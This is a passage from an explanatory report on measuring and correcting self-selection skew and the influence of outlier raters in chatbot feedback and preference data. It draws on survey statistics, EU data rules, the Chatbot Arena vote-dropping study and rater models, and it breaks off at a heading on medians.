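error = correlation of R and G × √((1 − f)/f) × standard deviation of G

In the example, the correlation is about 0.01, the middle term is 9.95 and the standard deviation of G is 0.5. Their product is 0.05, or 5 points.

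A correlation of 0.01 sounds negligible, but the middle term multiplies it almost tenfold because so few people rate. The usual margin of error for 10,000 ratings is about 1 point, so the developer would be confident that approval lies between 54% and 56%. A random sample of 100 people typically misses by about 5 points. The effective sample size of the 10,000 ratings is therefore about 100:

effective sample size ≈ f / (1 − f) ÷ correlation²

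Adding users doesn't make the ratings more accurate if response rates stay the same. With 100 million users, the developer would have a million ratings, but they would still be only about as accurate as 100 random ones. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". In the earlier example, where dissatisfied users rated five times as often as satisfied ones, measured approval was off by 36 points, which gives an effective sample size of about 1.

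Meng applied the identity to a large survey taken before the 2016 US presidential election. He compared the survey with the actual result and found a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting that support in the survey. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

The effective sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the correlation, so modest improvements in who responds increase it substantially. Cutting the correlation by 20% raises the effective sample size by 56%.

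The identity makes no statistical assumptions, but using it requires that recorded answers mean what they appear to mean. Users who click thumbs-up to say goodbye introduce a separate error. The correlation is also specific to each question, so the same raters could be almost perfectly representative on whether the AI's responses are too long but badly unrepresentative on whether they are too flattering.

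Nobody can calculate the correlation from the ratings alone, since everyone in that data responded. Meng could calculate it only because the election revealed the true result. A developer needs some comparable outside check. Meng suggests using correlations from similar datasets, so a company that measured the correlation carefully for one release could use it as a rough guide for the next, although a redesigned feedback button might change the correlation.

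### The vaccine surveys

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) used the US government's 2021 count of COVID-19 vaccinations to check three surveys that had asked American adults whether they had received a first dose. A survey run through Facebook had about 250,000 responses a week, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse had about 75,000 per wave, and an online panel run by Axios and Ipsos had about 1,000.

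By May, the Facebook survey overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points and the Household Pulse by 14. Their margins of error were tiny because the usual formula accounts for sample size but not for who chose to respond. The small panel's estimates were reliable, while the Facebook survey's 250,000 responses were, at their worst, no more accurate than a random sample of about 10 people. Meng's identity shows that a correlation of only about 0.01 can cause an error that large when one adult in a thousand responds.

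The choice of benchmark contributed to the problem. Facebook drew the sample from its own users and first weighted the answers to match them, but the researchers wanted to know about all American adults. The Household Pulse shows the limits of demographic checks. Its weights accounted for race and education, but its vaccination estimate was still off by more than ten points because vaccinated people were more likely to respond even among people of the same race and education.

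There is no official count of user satisfaction, but a company can compare raters with all users on how often they return, how long they have had an account, what they ask about and whether they pay. It doesn't need to know anyone's age or ethnicity to do this. If 80% of raters return the next month and only 55% of all users do, the raters are unusual in a way that probably affects their opinions. A match on these measures is reassuring but proves little about satisfaction, for the same reason that matching on race and education didn't make the Household Pulse's estimates accurate.

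### When demographics are missing

Most companies don't know the ethnicity, education or politics of the people who click their buttons. The obvious remedy is to ask, but a voluntary survey adds another round of self-selection. Suppose group B makes up 40% of users and 20% of raters, and its members are half as likely as group A's to answer demographic questions:

| | All users | Raters |
|---|---|---|
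| True share in group B | 40% | 20% |
| Share in group B among survey respondents | 25% | 11% |

Both survey figures are wrong, but in both rows the raters' odds of belonging to group B are 0.375 times those of all users. The developer can therefore recover the relative skew by giving the same survey to raters and to a random sample of users, as long as group B's reluctance is equally strong in both. Comparing the raters' 11% with a known 40% from another source would make the skew look much worse than it is.

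Language and region are easier to obtain, since many products already record them. An imbalance in either is evidence of skew, but a balance is weaker evidence that the raters are representative, because raters in the right proportions from Mexico and Spain might all be graduates living in large cities. These proxies also combine groups that a developer might want to separate, such as people in Madrid, Lima and Los Angeles who all use a Spanish-language setting.

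Some researchers infer identity from names, as OpenAI's usage study did for gender, and a language model could guess it from what people write. Errors in the guesses usually make skew look smaller. If a classifier labeled 80% of each group correctly, the gap in the example would shrink from 20 points (40% of users against 20% of raters) to 12 (44% against 32%). A developer who knows the error rates can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by the sum of the two groups' accuracy rates minus 1, which is 0.6 here.

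That correction fails if the classifier's accuracy differs between raters and other users. Suppose group B makes up 10% of both users and raters, and the classifier is right 80% of the time for users in general but 95% of the time for raters, because raters write more. It would estimate group B at 26% of users and 14% of raters, showing a skew that doesn't exist. Classifiers can also rely on topics, for example by labelling people who ask about football as men. A gap in ratings between "men" and "women" might then reflect a difference between conversations about football and other conversations.

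Without rater IDs, researchers can't tell how many people produced a set of ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that the preference datasets available to researchers often have timestamps but don't reliably include these IDs. Their paper is mainly about a bias that no demographic check would catch. They suggest that annotators working under prolonged stress may start to reward different answers, and that the effect would survive averaging if it pushed many of them in the same direction. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and have no results yet.

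### Asking the people who stayed silent

The most direct way to measure self-selection is to follow up with people who didn't rate. Suppose the developer of the million-user chatbot picks 1,000 silent users at random and asks each about a recent answer, and 600 reply, of whom 300 are satisfied. If those 600 are typical, approval among silent users is 50%, give or take 4 points. Silent users are 99% of the total, so 50% is also the best estimate for all users, and more useful than the 55% from the 10,000 clicks.

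The 400 who didn't reply could still differ from those who did. If all of them were dissatisfied, approval in the sample would be 30%, and if all were satisfied, it would be 70%. These worst-case bounds hold for the sample regardless of why people didn't reply, and they narrow as more people reply. Following up persistently with a small random sample is therefore more useful than running a larger survey that most people ignore. The sample should include people who have recently stopped using the product, because a pop-up inside it can't reach them.

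Without a follow-up, worst-case bounds are nearly useless. If 1% of users rate and 55% of them approve, true approval could be anywhere from 0.55% to 99.55%. A developer can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how much response rates differ between satisfied and dissatisfied users, in either direction:

| Largest assumed difference in response rates | Possible true approval |
|---|---|
| No limit | 0.55% to 99.55% |
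| 10 times | 11% to 92% |
| 2 times | 38% to 71% |
| 1.25 times | 49% to 60% |

The developer calculates each range from the measured odds of approval (55 to 45, or 1.22), dividing by the assumed ratio for the lower limit and multiplying by it for the upper one. The ranges ignore random error, which is small with 10,000 ratings. Even with a twofold difference, the developer can't tell whether most users are satisfied. Response rates in deployed systems can differ at least tenfold between topics, so the narrowest range needs a strong justification.

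Bounds are often more useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot than for estimating the true approval rate of either. If measured approval is 55% for one version and 75% for the other, and the developer is confident that satisfied users are equally over-represented in both samples, the developer can conclude that the second has higher true approval without knowing either true rate. That confidence may be misplaced if one version is so agreeable that it changes which users leave ratings.

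### EU rules on sensitive data

Testing for skew by ethnicity, religion or politics means handling data that EU law specially protects. The AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process such data to look for bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, added Article 4a, which extends this permission to companies that provide or use other AI systems and models, including general chatbots.

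The permission is narrow. The processing must be strictly necessary to detect or correct a bias that is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The company must also meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for instance by replacing names with codes.
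- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data wouldn't do.

Article 4a mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, which fits a chatbot that retrains on reactions to its own answers. But the regulation's examples are tools that assess applications for public permits and licences. A finding that one ethnic group prefers shorter answers would probably not be serious enough to qualify, but evidence that a chatbot gives that group worse medical advice might be. The ban on sharing could make it harder to bring in an outside auditor, and the deletion rule could make it harder to track the same skew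 over many releases. Article 4a also does not require companies to test for skew.

In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities had raised concerns about this use of sensitive data, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. They supported the aim of making the AI Act easier to apply, but warned against weakening people's rights over their data.

According to the annotations to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, the specially protected categories include ethnic origin, political opinions, religious and philosophical beliefs, trade-union membership, health and sexual orientation. They do not include age, gender, language or region, so a developer can test for skew by age without relying on Article 4a, although ordinary data protection law still applies. Developers cannot avoid the rules by inferring a protected characteristic instead of collecting it. In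 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that information that indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation also counts as sensitive data.

A separate proposal to change the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, would do little to help measure skew. According to a note from the Council of the EU, the proposed exemption covers AI developers who end up with sensitive data without aiming to process it. A company that asks its raters about their religion does aim to process such data, so the exemption would not cover it. EU governments agreed on their position on the wider package in October 2026, and the GDPR changes were still only planned in mid-November, according to the *Digitaler Omnibus* page of the German news site netzpolitik.org.

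## How can the influence of outliers be measured?

To measure the influence of outliers, a developer has to count the ratings each person gave and then check whether the most active or unusual people change the result. Comparing raters with a benchmark isn't enough on its own, because it counts each person once, however many ratings they give, and so can't show whether a few people supply most of the ratings.

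### Concentration

The simplest measure is the share of ratings that comes from the most active 1% of raters. In the earlier example, 990 people gave one rating each and 10 heavy users gave 200 each, so the top 1% supplied 67% of the 2,990 ratings.

A Lorenz curve shows the whole distribution. The developer sorts people from least to most active and plots the running share of ratings against the running share of people. Equal contributions give a straight diagonal. In the example, the least active 99% of people gave only 33% of the ratings. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve. It is 0 if everyone contributes equally and close to 1 if one person contributes nearly everything.

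Another measure is the effective number of users, where m is the number of ratings each person gave:

effective number of users = (sum of m)² / sum of m²

In the example, this is 2,990² / (990 × 1² + 10 × 200²), or about 22. The ratings of these 1,000 people are about as concentrated as those of 22 people who each gave the same number of ratings. Two ratings drawn at random with replacement have about a 1 in 22 chance of coming from the same person.

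The effective number can reveal a problem that the other measures miss:

| 1,000 raters | Top 1% share | Gini | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives 3 ratings | 1% | 0 | 1,000 |
| Ten give 200 each, the rest give 1 | 67% | 0.66 | 22 |
| One gives 1,991, the rest give 1 | 67% | 0.66 | 2 |

Even incomplete figures can set an upper limit on the effective number. For example, Lai's published counts of posts about GPT‑4o imply that the effective number of accounts was at most about 100 out of 381.

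All these measures depend on the period they cover. Over a single day, almost everyone who rates may do so only once, but over a year heavy users can accumulate many more ratings than others. The measures also count accounts, so a person with two accounts counts as two people. A company that strips user IDs from its feedback has to calculate the measures before it removes them. It should also calculate them for each topic, because a product with thousands of effective users overall may have only one for a topic such as Welsh poetry.

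### Clustering

Twenty ratings from one person usually carry less information than 20 ratings from 20 people, because someone who disliked one answer is more likely to dislike the next. The within-user correlation measures this. It is 0 if two ratings from the same person are no more alike than ratings from different people, and 1 if each person always gives the same rating. When everyone gives m ratings, the design effect is:

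design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × within-user correlation

The design effect formula comes from the variance of the sum of one person's m ratings. If the ratings were independent, this variance would be m times the variance of a single rating. Correlation adds a covariance for each of the m × (m − 1) ordered pairs of ratings. The design effect is the resulting variance divided by the variance under independence.

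Suppose 100 people give 20 ratings each, and the correlation between ratings from the same person is 0.1. The design effect is 2.9, so the 2,000 ratings are as precise as about 690 independent ones. Collecting more ratings from the same 100 people can't raise that number above 1,000, which is the number of people divided by the correlation.

When people give different numbers of ratings, m in the formula becomes the sum of m² divided by the sum of m. This is about 134 in the heavy-user example, because most ratings come from people who gave 200:

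| Within-user correlation | Design effect | The 2,990 ratings are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,990 |
| 0.01 | 2.3 | 1,280 |
| 0.05 | 7.7 | 390 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 108 |
| 1 | 134 | 22 |

The last row is the effective number of users, which is therefore the worst case for an average that counts every rating equally.

A developer can avoid estimating the correlation by resampling whole users. The developer draws 1,000 people at random from the 1,000 raters, allowing repeats, and recalculates approval using all of each person's ratings. Approval is about 37% in a draw with 7 heavy users and about 31% in one with 13. The spread of results over thousands of draws shows how much the approval figure depends on which users gave ratings.

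Grouping ratings by user doesn't account for similarities between users. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that shared working conditions could make annotators' errors correlated, which would reduce the effective sample size further.

### Rechecking the Love-reaction test

Han and colleagues did not account for clustering in their significance test for Meta's Love-reaction experiment. They treated every prompt as independent, using a million prompts per version and a baseline of 1,000 Love reactions per million.

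The moderate version's 9.7% lift is 97 extra reactions. The standard error of the difference is about 46, so the lift is 2.12 standard errors from zero (p = 0.034). The aggressive version's 280 extra reactions are 5.87 standard errors from zero.

A design effect multiplies the standard error by its square root. A result stays significant at the 5% level as long as it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so the largest design effect it can withstand is:

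- **9.7% lift:** (2.12 / 1.96)² = 1.17
- **28% lift:** (5.87 / 1.96)² = 9.0

These limits are a recalculation from the published figures. The paper doesn't report the within-user correlation, so the true design effect is unknown. It depends on how many people send hearts. The scenarios below all produce the same overall rate of 0.1%, and assume that each user sends 10 prompts:

| Who sends hearts | Correlation | Design effect | 9.7% lift | 28% lift |
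|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, on 0.1% of replies | 0 | 1 | Significant | Significant |
| 10% of users, on 1% of replies | 0.009 | 1.08 | Significant | Significant |
| 1% of users, on 10% of replies | 0.1 | 1.9 | Not significant | Significant |

If each user sent 100 prompts instead, the 9.7% lift would lose significance in the middle scenario too, and the 28% lift would lose significance in the last scenario.

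Clustering would change the uncertainty of the estimated lifts but not the estimates themselves. At a design effect of 1.9, the 95% confidence interval for the moderate version would run from about −3% to 22%, instead of from 0.7% to 18.7%. The test may have had more data than the calculation assumes, since each version received "at least" a million prompts. Meta could measure the uncertainty directly by resampling users from its logs.

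### Removing a person or a vote

Removing heavy users changes nothing if they agree with everyone else, so a concentrated dataset isn't necessarily distorted. To measure one user's influence, a developer can leave out that user's ratings, refit the model and compare the results. In the heavy-user example, leaving out one heavy user raises approval from 33.2% to 34.2%, while leaving out one dissatisfied occasional rater raises it by about 0.01 percentage points.

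Refitting takes little compute for an average but a lot for a large reward model, which would need a new training run for every user. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a rating without retraining. They calculate how fast the result starts to change as the rating's weight falls from 1, then extrapolate to a weight of 0 by assuming that the rate of change stays constant.

The shortcut works well in simple cases, such as the earlier vote in which 75 of 100 people picked answer A over answer B. Removing one vote for B widens the score gap by 0.041, close to the 0.040 that the shortcut predicts. Removing one vote for A narrows it by 0.013, as predicted.

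*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) applies influence functions to reward models. In its experiments, they could detect complex labeler biases in preference data. The estimates are rougher for a large neural network than in the two-answer case, so a developer should retrain without the flagged ratings before relying on the estimates.

### Two votes on Chatbot Arena

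Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes and ranks the models. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, tested how few votes they would have to remove to change such a ranking:

1. Fit scores to all the votes.
2. Take two closely ranked models and estimate each vote's influence on the gap between them.
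3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leading model ahead, up to a chosen limit such as 1% of the data.
4. Refit the scores and check whether the order has changed.

In an old public sample of 57,477 votes, removing two (0.003%) changed which version of GPT‑4 ranked first. Both voters had preferred an answer from a much lower-ranked model. One had asked for C++ projects to put on a CV, and chose a list of general software ideas over one focused on C++. When the researchers had GPT‑5.1 compare the answers, it predicted that a typical user would prefer GPT‑4's. But the voters may have had reasons that GPT‑5.1 had no information about, such as wanting something shorter.

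The team ran the same check on other rankings, including one of basketball teams:

| Ranking | Votes or games removed to change first place | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 | 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (web development) | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
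| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 40 | 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench consists of 80 questions designed to separate models by ability, and its human judges were mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues think expert judges and careful questions probably explain its stability. Expert judges can't be the whole explanation, because MT-bench was also fairly stable with an AI judge. It also ranks only six models, so the leaders may have been further apart.

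### Why near-ties are fragile

The Chatbot Arena result is less surprising than it sounds, because the two versions of GPT‑4 were almost tied. Suppose 1,000 people vote and A beats B by 501 to 499. Removing three of A's votes makes B the winner, but the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the original vote was too close to show that A was better.

When the researchers excluded every comparison involving the second-placed model, they had to remove 38 votes to change the leader. When they excluded the models in second to fifth place, they had to remove 63, or about 0.1% of the original total. The number of votes needed rose as the gap between the leader and the next model widened, but it remained small.

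The share of votes removed can also mislead when datasets differ in size. In a two-way vote, removing about 2% of the votes from a sample of 10,000 is enough to erase a lead that is barely statistically significant, but in a sample of a million, removing only 0.2% is enough. The figure is lower because the larger sample has a smaller margin of error, so a narrower lead counts as significant, not because the sample is less reliable.

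Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking that allows for random error by treating models with overlapping confidence intervals as tied. Removing 29 votes changed which models shared first place in that ranking. A confidence interval shows how much the scores would vary between random samples, while Huang and colleagues searched one sample for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most. When they instead removed 1% of Chatbot Arena's votes at random, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. In every other dataset, it stayed the same in all 100.

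The method removes individual votes, so it doesn't directly measure the influence of a user. A developer concerned about heavy users would add up the estimated influence of each user's votes, then remove all the votes of the most influential users and refit the model.

### From a fragile ranking to a trained model

A ranking can flip even when the scores barely change. In the vote of 501 to 499, removing three votes for A changes the score gap from 0.004 in A's favour to 0.002 in B's. Suppose the answers represent two styles that the starting model uses equally often. At a beta of 0.1, training would then make the chatbot use A's style 49.5% of the time instead of 51%, a difference users would hardly notice.

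The two votes on Chatbot Arena therefore don't show that so few votes could transform a chatbot. They matter more when a developer makes an all-or-nothing choice, such as releasing whichever version ranks first.

A stable ranking doesn't prove that training is safe from outliers. The ranking summarises thousands of votes on many topics, while a reward model also has to score answers on topics that only one person has rated. Removing that person's ratings might leave the overall ranking the same but completely change how the chatbot answers questions on those topics.

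### Outliers that hide each other

A common rule treats a value as an outlier if it is more than three standard deviations from the average. Suppose 20 people score an answer. If 19 give about 60 and one gives 0, the 0 is 4.4 standard deviations below the average, and the rule flags it. If three people give 0, the zeros lower the average and raise the standard deviation, so each 0 is only 2.4 standard deviations away and the rule flags none of them. Statisticians call this masking.

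Masking also affects influence scores. In the heavy-user example, leaving out any one of the ten heavy users raises approval by about 1 point, because the other nine still keep it low. Adding up the ten separate effects predicts a rise of 9.5 points, but removing all ten users raises approval by 27 points, from 33% to 60%.

Huang and colleagues' check of Chatbot Arena adds up the separate effects of individual votes, so it can miss groups of votes that matter only together. When the check finds a set of votes that changes the ranking, refitting the ranking without those votes confirms the result, but the ranking may still be fragile if the check finds no such set.

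Removing outliers one at a time can reveal a cluster of them. The developer removes the most influential person, refits, recalculates everyone's influence and repeats. In the example, removing the first heavy user raises approval by 1 point and removing the last raises it by 7, because no other heavy users are left to mask the last one's effect.

*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) compares this stepwise method with several alternatives for linear regression, using test cases that include a small clump of points far from the rest. Only the stepwise method that calculated the effect of each removal exactly passed every test. Results that aren't near-ties can also be fragile. In a trial of microcredit (small loans) that the paper cites, removing 15 of more than 16,500 households reversed the result and made the opposite conclusion statistically significant.

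The stepwise method requires a refit after every removal, which is practical for an average or a leaderboard but rarely for a large reward model. It takes less computation to first group accounts that behave alike, for instance by rating the same topics in the same way, and then test the effect of removing each whole group.

### Strict, careless or different?

Influence scores show which raters affect the result most, but not why those raters differ from others. A rater may score harshly, click carelessly, or have a consistent preference that few others share. The best way to handle the ratings depends on the reason, so statisticians have built models that try to tell these cases apart.

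The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, estimates severity:

log-odds of score k rather than k − 1 = quality of the answer − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − the rater's threshold for score k

A rater who is one unit more severe than another has 0.37 times the odds of giving the same answer a higher score. The thresholds describe how each person uses the scale, so the model can distinguish someone who gives low scores from someone who stays near the middle.

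*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the model to scores that 15 trained raters had given to summaries of news articles. T5 had the highest raw average of the AI summarisers. After the adjustment, two summarisers trained on human feedback moved ahead of it, apparently because more severe raters had scored at least one of them. The researchers call this a proof of concept. They fitted the model to each summariser separately because they couldn't estimate a joint model, so the adjusted scores may not be fully comparable across summarisers.

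Raters can seem to disagree more than they do when some score more harshly than others. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four people scored 148 submissions from teams, and each rater's average score fell between 3.05 and 5.36. Krippendorff's alpha was close to zero, the level expected if they agreed only by chance. But their scores for the teams correlated at 0.35 to 0.55, so they partly agreed about which teams were better. Because all four scored every submission, the differences in harshness cancelled out when the researchers compared teams.

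Different users' thumbs ratings usually don't cover the same answers, so if a user gives a thumbs-down to 80% of answers, the developer can't tell whether the user is severe or the answers were bad. Showing some of the same answers to several people would help. Severity can also change during a session or depend on what someone rated just before, according to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), whereas many rater models treat it as fixed.

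In pairwise votes, severity cancels out but reliability still varies. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, add a reliability number for each rater to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−reliability × (score A − score B)))

If A's score is 1 point higher than B's, a rater with a reliability of 1 picks A 73% of the time. A rater with a reliability of 0 chooses at random, and one with a reliability of −1 picks A 27% of the time. The method alternates between estimating the scores and estimating each rater's reliability until both settle. In experiments on real and artificial data, it worked well with many careless or hostile raters. It doesn't need test questions with known answers, which developers can give to paid annotators but can't easily insert into a user's own conversation.

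The model assumes that one set of scores is right for everyone, which is dangerous when groups disagree. Suppose group A supplies most of the votes and group B consistently prefers the opposite answers. The scores will follow group A, and group B's members will get negative reliabilities. The model will then count their votes for Y as evidence for X.

A developer can't tell from votes alone which side is "reversed", because changing the sign of every score and every reliability leaves the predicted votes the same. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) also describes this ambiguity. The developer has to decide using an outside assumption, usually that most raters are reliable, which builds the majority's view into the answer.

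*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) avoids this by estimating a separate correct label for each group, along with each rater's tendency to answer carelessly. In a simulation of 150 raters, 80% in one group and 20% in another, its estimates of how careful each rater was correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a standard model that assumes one correct label. The standard models also became worse at recovering the minority's labels as the groups disagreed more.

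The simulation matched the method's assumption that careful members of a group always agree, which isn't true of real groups. Demographics explain only a small part of why people rate the same text differently, so a model given only a rater's age and gender would still misclassify much of their personal taste as carelessness. Ivey and colleagues suggest that developers could instead group raters by how they behave.

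### Inconsistency among typical raters

Rater models often treat inconsistency as the mark of a bad rater, but ordinary raters are inconsistent too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for cases in which one person had rated two very similar items on a 100-point scale. They counted a difference of at least 15 points as a conflict:

| Dataset | Similar pairs | Conflicting pairs | Median rater's conflict rate |
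|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (quality of chatbot answers) | 683 | 20% | 56% |
| PluriHarms (harmfulness of prompts) | 673 | 36% | 37% |

The two PRISM percentages differ widely. Either raters with few similar pairs were much less consistent than raters with many, or the median excludes raters who had no conflicts. The lower figure is a safer estimate of how often a similar pair produced a conflict.

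One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the participant had no real preference about a routine greeting. But participants saw replies from up to four models to each opening message, so the reply may have looked better or worse depending on the others shown with it.

In PluriHarms, one person gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and zero to a reworded version. For prompt pairs the researchers judged equivalent, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

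These inconsistencies don't always average out. The less consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Excluding the highly inconsistent raters changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful in 18.6% of cases. Part of the 13-point difference could come from the limits of the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The study didn't test whether excluding the highly inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

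Demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't screen for it when recruiting raters. One strange rating also isn't good evidence that someone is an outlier. Suppose a person's repeated ratings of the same answer have a standard deviation of 20 points. About 5% of those ratings will be at least 40 points from the person's average. If 1,000 such people all hold the same opinion and give one rating each, about 50 of them will still look like outliers.

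With 25 ratings from each person, the standard deviation of a person's average falls to 4 points, and a lasting difference of 40 points is easy to recognise. But most users rate far less often, so a developer can reliably identify unusual opinions only among users who rate often.

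## How can skew and outlier influence be reduced?

The standard remedies for skew and for outliers conflict, because protecting a minority means giving rare views more weight, while outlier filters give them less.

Suppose 100 people score an answer from 0 to 10. Ninety-five of them give it 8 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The other five speak a small language in which the answer makes no sense, and each gives it a 2. The three-standard-deviation rule described earlier, used as a filter, gives these results:

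| Speakers of the small language | Average of all scores | Standard deviation | Distance of each 2 from the average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 7.7 | 1.63 | −3.5 | Filter deletes all five |
| 8 in 100 | 7.5 | 1.89 | −2.9 | Filter keeps all eight |

With five speakers, filtering raises the average to 8 and removes all evidence that the answer fails in one language. With eight, the same complaint stays in the data because the low scores keep one another from being flagged as outliers.

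Weighting has the opposite effect. If speakers of the language make up 10% of the target population, doubling their share of the total lowers the average from 7.7 to 7.4. But if the developer runs the filter first, none of these speakers remain to be weighted. Comparing people only with others who use the same language would keep all five, but it would also keep five spammers who had chosen that language setting. The developer can't tell from the scores alone whether the five are speakers of the language or spammers, and so has to find out why they gave low scores.

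### Weighting the ratings

Post-stratification weighting corrects a known imbalance between groups. Each group's weight is its share of the target population divided by its share of the raters. In the earlier age example, with 2,000 raters and a chatbot's current users as the target, the weights are:

| | Under 35 | 35 to 54 | 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Share of raters | 60% | 28% | 12% |
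| Weight | 0.83 | 1.07 | 1.67 |

A developer can use the weights to calculate an average, or to train a reward model by multiplying each rating's contribution to the training error by its weight. In the earlier vote between styles X and Y, each vote from group A would get a weight of 0.625 and each vote from group B 2.5. X's share would fall from 58% to the correct 40%.

Weighting makes the result less precise, because it relies more heavily on fewer people:

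effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

In the age example, the effective size is about 1,867, so weighting reduces precision as much as losing 133 ratings would. If the target were all adults, the weights would be 0.5, 1.07 and 3.33, and the effective size would fall to about 1,108. One careless rater aged 55 or over would then count as much as nearly seven raters under 35. Statisticians often cap the largest weights, which reduces noise but leaves some skew.

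Post-stratification requires the target population's share in every cell, such as women under 35, while raking needs only separate totals for each characteristic. Suppose users are split equally by age group and by gender, but the raters are 500 younger men, 200 younger women, 200 older men and 100 older women. The developer first scales the two age groups to equal totals, which leaves men with 69% of the weight. Scaling the genders to equal totals then leaves younger people with 48.9% of the weight. Repeating both steps soon makes both splits very close to equal.

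Raking assumes that correcting the totals for each variable separately is enough. In the earlier example, where younger women and older men were scarce but age and gender each looked balanced, raking would leave every weight at 1. Post-stratification on the four age-gender combinations would correct the imbalance but reduce the effective sample size from 1,000 ratings to 640.

Multilevel regression with post-stratification is designed for data with many small demographic cells. The developer fits a model that predicts approval from traits such as age, gender and region, then combines its prediction for each cell with the ratings from that cell. Finally, the developer averages the results, weighting each cell by its share of the target population.

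Suppose only one of four raters in a cell approves, but the model predicts 60% approval based on similar cells. If true approval in a cell usually differs from the model's prediction by about 10 points, the method will estimate about 55%. With 400 raters and the same 25% approval, it will estimate about 27%. This prevents four people from causing a false alarm, but it also hides a small group's unusual opinion until enough of its members rate. Because the method estimates approval and doesn't produce a weight for each rating, it suits judging a release better than training a reward model.

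### When raters differ from their own group

All these methods assume that within each cell, the people who rate have the same opinions on average as the people who don't. Weighting can make the error worse when this is false. Suppose younger raters are typical of younger users, but the few older people who rate are mostly those with a complaint:

| | Younger | Older | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
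| Share of users | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| True approval | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Number of raters | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Approval among raters | 80% | 20% | 74% |
| Approval after weighting | 80% | 20% | 50% |

The unweighted figure is 4 points too high, and the weighted one is 20 points too low. After weighting, the raters match the users' ages exactly, so a demographic check would miss the error. The Census Bureau's vaccine survey failed in a similar way despite its weights for race and education.

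Weighting ratings by factors that affect both who rates and what they think, such as the topic of the conversation or how often someone returns, helps reduce skew. Checking whether the weighting was enough requires outside information, such as a follow-up with people who didn't rate.

A developer can recruit a panel instead of waiting for users to click a feedback button. The developer invites people from the target population, ideally at random, and pays them to rate the same set of answers. In the vaccine comparison, the small panel was more accurate than the two much larger surveys. The results still depend on who accepts the invitation, and a panel that only fills quotas for age and gender can be unrepresentative in other ways. A panel that rates prepared answers also can't reveal problems in conversations its members would never have. Panels are therefore better for checking the bias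 in ordinary feedback than for replacing it.

### Limiting each person's contribution

In the earlier example with ten heavy users among 1,000 raters, the developer could count one vote per user, or cap how many of each person's ratings count:

| Maximum counted per user | Ratings counted | Heavy users' share | Approval | Effective number of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% | 60% | 1,000 |
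| 5 | 1,040 | 5% | 58% | 872 |
| 20 | 1,190 | 17% | 53% | 284 |
| No cap | 2,990 | 67% | 33% | 22 |

A developer can cap a heavy user's influence without discarding any of their ratings. If the cap is 5 and the user has submitted 200 ratings, the developer can give each a weight of 5/200, which preserves the range of topics the ratings cover.

The within-user correlation suggests how tight the cap should be. If heavy users have the same opinions on average as everyone else, the most precise average gives a user with m ratings a total weight of:

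m / (1 + (m − 1) × within-user correlation)

If the correlation between ratings from the same person is 0.2, a person with 200 ratings should count about 4.9 times as much as a person with one, and nobody should count more than five times as much, however many ratings they give. If the correlation is 0.01, the person with 200 ratings should count about 67 times as much, and a cap of 5 would discard a lot of information.

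Caps apply to each account, so someone with 50 accounts can evade them. A company that deletes user IDs before training can't apply caps afterwards. Caps can also leave specialised topics with little data. If the ten heavy users are the only people who write Welsh poetry with the chatbot, a cap of 5 reduces 2,000 ratings on the subject to the weight of 50.

### Medians and trimmed means

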